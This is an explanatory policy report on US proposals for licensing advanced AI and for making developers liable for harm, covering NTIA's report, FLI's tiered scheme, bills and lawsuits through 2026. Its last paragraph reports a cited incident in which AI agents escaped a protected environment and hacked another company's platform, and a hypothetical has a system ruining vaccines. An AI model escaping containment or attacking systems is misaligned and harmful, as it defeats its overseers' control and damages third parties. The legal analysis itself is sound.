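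NTIA thought the notification model could be useful for limited-risk AI, but warned that it could slow or discourage development. The FDA's version generally requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, not just to notify the agency. This resembles OpenAI's proposed trigger. A new model no more capable than one already shown to be safe could go through the notification process, while a more capable one would need full approval. NTIA did not develop the idea this far.

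NTIA was also interested in monitoring AI systems after release. It called the FDA's database of adverse incidents exemplary and compared it with the aviation system for reporting safety problems. A similar database for AI would let users report failures, although NTIA worried that there would be too many reports without a clear definition of what to include. This is close to the lifelong monitoring that Tegmark wanted, except that there would be no licence that could be withdrawn.

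Commenters had proposed several designs for the cross-sector federal capacity in NTIA's seventh recommendation. Google DeepMind wanted sector regulators to work with guidance from a central agency such as NIST, while Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, suggested a new independent agency or a Cabinet-level post. NTIA wanted the federal government to set common baseline requirements, keep registries of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits, and provide evaluation and certification "as needed", but it did not choose between existing agencies and new ones for this work.

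Tegmark's central authority would have registered large training runs, so officials would know about a model before it existed. With NTIA's registry of deployments, they would learn about it once someone had put it to use, which makes the registry a poor basis for licensing training.

Some critics thought even this went too far. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation said that businesses should hire more developers and engineers rather than auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster. Voluntary frameworks do adapt faster, but a company can also drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

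### Licensing bills since 2023

The United States had no general licensing requirement for training or releasing advanced AI at the start of 2026, and it appears to have none now. Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required only reports. California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require a licence either. Companies need export licences to ship the most advanced AI chips to some countries, but those licences don't control what a developer trains or releases at home.

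A summary on the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* page describes a plan to license the hardware for frontier AI and the creation and dissemination of frontier systems. It says this would probably require substantial new legislation, which could be years away. Until then, according to the summary, the government would have to rely on its existing powers.

The Blumenthal and Hawley proposal that FLI endorsed was a short framework, not a bill. It would have required licences for sophisticated general-purpose models and for models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. An independent body would have run the licensing.

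Two later bills proposed something close to licensing. One was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill did not require systems to pass the tests, so a developer could still release a model that had done very badly on them.

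## Developer liability for harm

Unlike an audit or a licensing decision, a liability claim comes after a system has hurt someone, although the prospect of a claim can change what a company does beforehand. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put liability fourth on its April 2023 list, and NTIA put it at the end of its accountability chain.

### FLI's position in 2023

*Policymaking in the Pause*, FLI's April paper, recommended making developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI likely to be used in critical functions, liable for harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. This covered harm to individuals, property, communities and society, though it is unclear who would sue on behalf of society. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised a deployment, an injured person could sue the developer and the deployer together. The recommendation did not address contracts that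 pass responsibility to deployers or users.

It is unclear whether FLI told NTIA the same thing. Its *Engaging with AI Executive Orders* page lists no comment to NTIA among its responses to federal agencies, but the page is about executive orders, and the RFC did not come from one.

### Who pays for a $10 million loss

To win a negligence case, a claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove fault, but must still prove what caused the harm and, in product cases, usually that the product was defective.

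Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties, which must then recover the others' shares. The alternative is several liability, where each party owes only its own share.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a general-purpose model. A deployer retrains it, which weakens a safeguard, and uses it to run cold-storage warehouses. The system turns off the cooling and ruins $10 million of a wholesaler's vaccines. The deployer was careless. If the developer is also liable, the court assigns 70% of the responsibility to the deployer and 30% to the developer.

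| Rule | If the deployer can pay | If the deployer has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the developer was careful | Deployer pays $10 million | Wholesaler gets nothing |
| Negligence by both, several liability | Deployer pays $7 million, developer $3 million | Developer pays $3 million, wholesaler loses $7 million |
| Negligence by both, joint and several liability | Wholesaler can collect $10 million from the developer, who can recover $7 million from the deployer | Developer pays $10 million |
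| Strict liability for the developer, joint and several | The same, even if the developer was careful | Developer pays $10 million, even if it was careful |

Now suppose the deployer had promised in its contract with the developer to cover the developer's losses. The wholesaler can still sue the developer, because it never signed that contract. If the deployer is solvent, the developer can pass its $3 million on to the deployer as well, but if the deployer is bankrupt, the promise is worthless.

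A developer's terms with its own users are different because the users agreed to them. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) quoted, proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract. Without a similar rule, developers could more easily evade FLI's proposals.

American product law generally makes a seller responsible for defects that existed when the product left its control, but a substantial later change can relieve the seller of liability. The developer in this example could also raise that defence, and the last row of the table assumes that the court rejects it.

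### Whether liability would make developers careful

A company that keeps the profits from a risky product while other people bear the losses from accidents will take too many risks. Suppose a better safeguard would cost the developer $200,000 and cut the chance of the warehouse accident from 5% to 1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it would reduce the expected loss by $400,000 (4% of $10 million). A developer who expects to bear the whole loss will buy it, but one who expects to bear only 30% will not, because it would save only $120,000. The deployer could make up the difference by paying more for a safer model, but only if it can tell which models are safer.

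Negligence law would also make the developer buy the safeguard if a court could tell it was worth the money. To do so, the court would need to know roughly what the developer knew about the risk, which is a lot to expect when developers themselves can't predict what their models will do. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know this. Strict liability also makes developers pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, which gives them a reason to build fewer dangerous systems or spend more on research into making them safe.

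Liability gives companies a weaker incentive to prevent harm as the harm grows, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a company worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it bears at most 5% of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large losses, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. For example, if a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of uninsurable damage, the expected loss is $100 million. If such a model would cause two smaller accidents on average, adding $50 million to each award would make the developer pay the full expected loss.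 Weil's idea is the best available answer, but courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously. The proposal also has no effect if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

Liability is hard to prove even for ordinary harms, partly because injured people may not know that AI was involved. Joint and several liability spares claimants from working out which company in the supply chain was most at fault, but they must still show that the AI caused the harm. This would be especially hard after an attack by someone who used a downloaded model and left no record of which one.

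These rules would affect small and open developers unevenly, with most of the burden falling on those large enough to be worth suing but too small to absorb the loss. A developer who gives a model away has no sales revenue to pay damages, cannot see what people do with the model, and cannot withdraw it. Under joint and several liability, it could owe $10 million for harm caused by a stranger's carelessness. But a developer with no assets has little to lose from a lawsuit, so liability hardly deters it.

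### What other commenters wanted

The Campaign for AI Safety's position was closest to FLI's. According to NTIA, it wanted laws on the joint responsibility of AI laboratories, providers and the businesses that use AI, and compared them to rules that make polluters pay. Anthropic warned that holding developers "solely responsible for all potential harms" could hinder progress. FLI did not ask for sole responsibility, but its approach would leave a developer solely responsible when every other liable party is bankrupt.

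Salesforce argued that it sells general tools intended for low-risk purposes, and that its customers are responsible for how they use them. Global Partners Digital wanted liability to fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. That principle does not settle the warehouse case, because the deployer knew what the system was controlling, while the developer knew how easily retraining could weaken the safeguard.

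Other commenters saw little need for new rules. Stout, Albrecht and colleagues (2023), in *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics*, wanted a careful look at how AI interacts with each part of existing law instead of one overarching framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce held a similar view. Senator Dick Durbin, however, pointed out that some existing statutes require proof of intent, so a company might escape them by letting software make the decision. CAIDP thought accountability mechanisms would have no meaningful effect without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

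The twenty-three attorneys general wanted developers to disclose key elements of high-risk systems so that people could judge which systems were fair. As NTIA's accountability chain implies, disclosure would also help injured people sue under any of the rules in the table, and FLI's rules would work poorly without it.

Several commenters asked for safe harbors, which protect people from legal action for specified conduct, and most wanted them to cover those who test AI. Mozilla wanted to shield outside auditors from retaliation for publishing unfavourable results, and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested narrow protection for industry and researchers who take part in good-faith audits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) later proposed that AI companies commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

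This kind of safe harbor would probably strengthen FLI's scheme, because researchers would find more of the evidence that injured people need. A safe harbor for developers would weaken the scheme, because a company could follow the specified steps and owe nothing for the harm it caused. Durbin opposed exempting developers, deployers or users from liability, and Global Partners Digital considered liability waivers inappropriate.

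### NTIA's recommendation

NTIA thought courts, agencies and legislatures would work out how AI liability should operate. It noted that existing law already applies to AI. Four federal agencies had said so in a joint statement, and the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data.

Section 4.1 of the final report mostly lists questions. NTIA asked who should be responsible for harm, how strict and fault-based liability should apply, whether some parties should bear a larger share, and whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. It also asked whether existing laws were sufficient and which safe harbors would protect research and trustworthy practices. It wanted policymakers to examine safe harbors thoroughly and to consult both the people AI affects and those the safe harbors would protect.

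In its third recommendation, NTIA asked federal agencies to work with stakeholders on recommendations about applying existing liability rules to AI "and, as needed, supplementing them". NTIA left open who should pay and under what standard of fault, though FLI had answered both questions in April 2023. A later agency could have followed NTIA's advice by proposing strict liability for developers or by proposing no new law at all.

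### FLI's scheme of June 2024

FLI gave its fullest account of liability three months after NTIA's final report, in *Turning Vision into Action*. The Future of Life Institute now proposed different rules for different systems:

- Developers of general-purpose systems trained with more than about 10^25 operations, or equally capable ones, would face strict liability.
- Developers of less powerful general-purpose systems above a lower threshold, such as 10^23 operations, would face a presumption of negligence. They would have to prove that they had taken reasonable care.
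- Systems built for one field, such as medicine, would follow that field's existing rules.

In the warehouse case, a careful developer in the top tier would still owe the $10 million if the deployer went bankrupt. In the middle tier, it would owe nothing if it could prove it had been careful, and a good audit might help it prove that.

FLI said that fewer than ten systems were above the top threshold at the time. The lower threshold would cover many more. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 7 billion weights on 2.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12), or about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, which is enough to put it in the middle tier. Such a model can run on a good laptop, so this tier would include many small and open developers.

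For the top tier, FLI relied on the legal category of "abnormally dangerous activity", which courts have applied to blasting. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. FLI argued that the risk was foreseeable because AI executives and researchers had warned of catastrophe, and that the activity was uncommon because only a handful of companies could train such models.

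The argument about common usage is shaky. The American Law Institute's commentary on this rule treats electricity transmission as common even if only one company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A court could reason the same way about an AI model that hundreds of millions of people use. The category is also limited to physical harm, including property damage, so it would cover the ruined vaccines but not a purely financial loss.

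FLI's version of joint and several liability also has a gap. It would apply where existing law does not explicitly divide liability another way, but many states have statutes that do. FLI said it should cover "all advanced GPAIS" (general-purpose AI systems) but did not say whether this would override those statutes.

FLI wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies from liability for their systems' outputs. Its chapter on open-source AI proposed a milder standard than its chapter on liability, requiring developers to take all reasonable measures to prevent retraining for illegal purposes and to pay for the resulting harm if they fail to. That is closer to negligence than to strict liability, and FLI did not explain how the two standards would apply together to a very powerful open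 model.

### Legislation and lawsuits since 2025

NTIA had pointed to a European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022. The proposal would have kept fault-based liability but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. FLI's middle tier would instead presume that the defendant was at fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software as a product, is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

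Bills in Congress have sought both to limit and to expand developers' liability. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would give developers a safe harbor from liability when professionals such as doctors use their AI, provided the developers publish specified technical information. That September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers under federal product liability rules and restrict contract terms that waive users' rights. It would also treat a deployer who substantially changes a system as its developer, which would matter a great deal to the wholesaler.

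Congress had not regulated AI as of November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). By the end of September, senators from both parties were pushing for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

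Courts have begun to treat chatbots as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could extend to any company that supplies a model for someone else's app. The parties later settled, so the case produced no final ruling on either point.

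ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 product liability suits by 7 November 2025, eight of them against OpenAI. According to the law firm Jones Walker, California courts combined about a dozen related cases in February 2026. The firm also found that early rulings had allowed strict liability and design-defect claims past the first stage, where a judge decides only whether a claim would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

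State governments are suing as well. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI's defence in another Florida case shows why the standard of fault matters. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting planned and had no duty to warn. Those arguments are strong against a negligence claim but would be weaker under strict liability, although the court would still have to decide whether ChatGPT or the gunman's own choice caused the deaths.

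None of these cases deals with a future catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The groups want an order, not damages, so the companies' inability to pay for a catastrophe would not defeat the claim. But they must persuade a state judge to use a law against unfair business practices to halt most of the frontier AI industry.
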